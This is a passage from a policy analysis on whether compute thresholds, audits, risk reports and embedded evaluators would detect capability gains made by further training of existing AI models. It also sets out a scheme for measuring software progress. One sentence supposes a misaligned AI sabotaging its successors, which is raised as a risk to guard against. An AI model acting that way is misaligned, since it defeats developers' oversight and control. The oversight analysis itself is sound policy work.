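| $5 \times 10^{25}$, original developer | no new notification, but existing duties continue | nothing, because the total is still below $10^{26}$ |
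| $9.95 \times 10^{25}$, original developer | the same | the model becomes a frontier model, because the total passes $10^{26}$ |
| $2 \times 10^{26}$, original developer | the same | existing duties continue |
| $5 \times 10^{25}$, another company | the company doesn't become the provider of a new model, because 2% is far below a third | nothing, because the total is still below $10^{26}$ |

Whether an improvement brings a model under Californian law can be arbitrary. The method and its benefit are the same in both rows, but the model in the second row crosses the threshold only because it was already just below it. In the first row, the developer would need more than fifty changes of this size to cross it.

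A compute report wouldn't reveal the gain either. The EU asks for compute to two significant figures, so the developer would report $5.1 \times 10^{25}$ instead of $5.0 \times 10^{25}$. The Commission allows a 30% error in these estimates, which is fifteen times the change.

Rules about testing are more likely to reveal the gain. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show that they comply in some other way. Signatories run light evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access. A developer that tests every month would probably detect the gain in the example, but one that tests after every 50% rise in compute would miss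 it.

Signatories must also reassess their safety framework if a model's abilities have changed materially, or are likely to, in a way that undermines the framework. A fivefold gain on important tests could well qualify. A developer that plans to release the improved version may also need to do a fuller assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code's full process applies before significant updates as well as before new models are released.

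### Reports, audits and evaluators

Other rules and promises rely on people inspecting a company's work. Some of the laws use compute to determine which companies they cover, but what those companies must report doesn't depend on how much compute an improvement took.

| Rule or promise | Who learns | What they learn | When | Does the public learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | the EU's AI Office | the company's full safety framework, including when it expects to reach a higher level of risk | within five working days of the company confirming or updating the framework | not in full |
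| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | summaries of risks from internal use | normally every three months | no, apart from the general framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | state regulators | risks from internal use | once the act is in force | not automatically |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | anyone who reads them | Anthropic's own account of its models' risks | when Anthropic publishes a report | yes, apart from what Anthropic leaves out |
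| Embedded evaluators | outsiders working inside the company | whatever the company lets them examine | potentially while the work is going on | only if the evaluators can publish |
| White House accord | an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | how well the company's internal controls work | depends on the audits | only if the company or auditor publishes |

The EU code is unusual in requiring forecasts. For each risk that a signatory divides into levels, it must estimate when it will have a model above the highest level it has reached so far, and give its assumptions. If the signatory expected warm-started improvements to bring that date forward by six months, the AI Office should learn of this from the next update.

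Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires companies to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so its main duties don't yet apply in December 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor can check a company's claims against its records, which a regulator reading a short summary can't do. But to detect an improvement made by training from an existing model, the auditor would have to examine internal checkpoints, not just confirm that the company followed its published procedures. An annual audit could also come many months after the improvement.

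Audits don't necessarily inform the public. An earlier draft of SB 53, included in CalMatters' record of the bill, called for yearly audits from 2030. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary, which the draft exempted from public-records requests. Lawmakers removed the audits before passing the bill.

Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. The reports can cover internal models as well as released ones, and the public can read them without waiting for a regulator. But Anthropic writes the reports and can change the policy that requires them. In the same revision, Semafor reported, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

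Embedded evaluators could learn of a warm-started gain soonest, because they could watch the work as it happens. Dario Amodei proposed them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to having them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too. How useful they are will depend on whether they can see every important checkpoint, choose their own tests, and warn anyone outside if they find something serious. An evaluator who sees only models close to release would have little advantage over existing outside testers.

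On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It could improve oversight within the companies without giving outsiders more information about how fast internal models are improving.

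### Measuring software progress directly

In their article for Forethought, Eth and Davidson propose that AI companies continuously measure their software progress and disclose the results to trusted third parties. These disclosures would show warm-started gains more directly than reports on compute or particular dangers, and could also give early warning of a software intelligence explosion.

They also propose that, before training or releasing a system, companies assess how well it could automate AI research, using tests and tracking how much existing AI tools help their staff. Companies would also commit to have precautions in place before letting AI speed up software progress beyond a set pace, such as five times the recent rate. The precautions would include security strong enough to stop government hackers, ways to prevent a misaligned AI from sabotaging its successors, and outside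 approval of the most important decisions.

Five times the usual pace is a very large change. If better methods normally multiply effective compute by 2.7 a year, they add about 9% a month. At five times that pace, they would add about 51% a month, or multiply effective compute by

$$2.7^5 \approx 143$$

in a year. A company would therefore want to raise the alarm well before it reached the limit, and Eth and Davidson suggest a buffer for this reason.

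They don't specify how to measure progress in existing models. One possible method would keep the starting checkpoint fixed.

1. The company and an evaluator choose an older checkpoint and a set of private tests.
2. Every month, the company applies its latest methods to that checkpoint, using the same amount of chip time each time.
3. The evaluator tests the result and calculates the compute-equivalent gain.
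4. The evaluator also tests the company's best internal model, to include gains from new base models.

If the fixed checkpoint improved quickly, the gains would come from warm-started methods. If only the best internal model improved, the gains would more likely come from new pretraining or more compute.

The measurements would use chips that the company wants for other work. If each monthly trial took two days on the whole cluster, it would use about 7% of the company's computing capacity. Testing a smaller checkpoint would take much less computing, but could miss methods that work only on large models, as reinforcement learning did in DeepSeek's early experiments. The company could also reduce the extra computing by sharing results from experiments it was already running, but it would then have more control over what the evaluator saw.

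Companies may also worry that the results would help rivals. An evaluator doesn't need to publish the methods, but if the public learned that one company had suddenly tripled its pace without new chips, competitors would know there was something worth finding. This is a good reason to give detailed results only to a trusted third party and tell the public less, such as whether progress is above or below twice the usual pace. The third party would also become a target for thieves. AI Frontiers argues that better oversight of internal models has to come with protection against rivals and hackers.

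Eth and Davidson hope that measurement would reassure competing companies and governments that nobody is about to pull far ahead, making it easier for them to agree on limits. But a report kept from the public can't reassure anyone who neither receives it nor trusts those who do.

Self-reporting is harder to fix. A company that measures itself can choose tests on which it has improved little, use only some of its methods or leave out its best checkpoint. Even an honest company can mislead itself. Anthropic's own models rated how much of its research AI leads, which is one reason to treat those figures with caution. Eth and Davidson recognise that software progress is hard to observe from outside, and say that assurance would work best through methods that require little trust.

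Evaluators could choose the tests themselves and ask for randomly chosen checkpoints, but they would first need a complete list of checkpoints. They could check the list against records of chip use, since an omitted training run would leave some chip time unexplained. Those records would have to be much more accurate than the EU's compute estimates. A missing two-day run would account for about 7% of a month's chip time if it used the whole cluster, and less than 1% if it used a tenth of the cluster.
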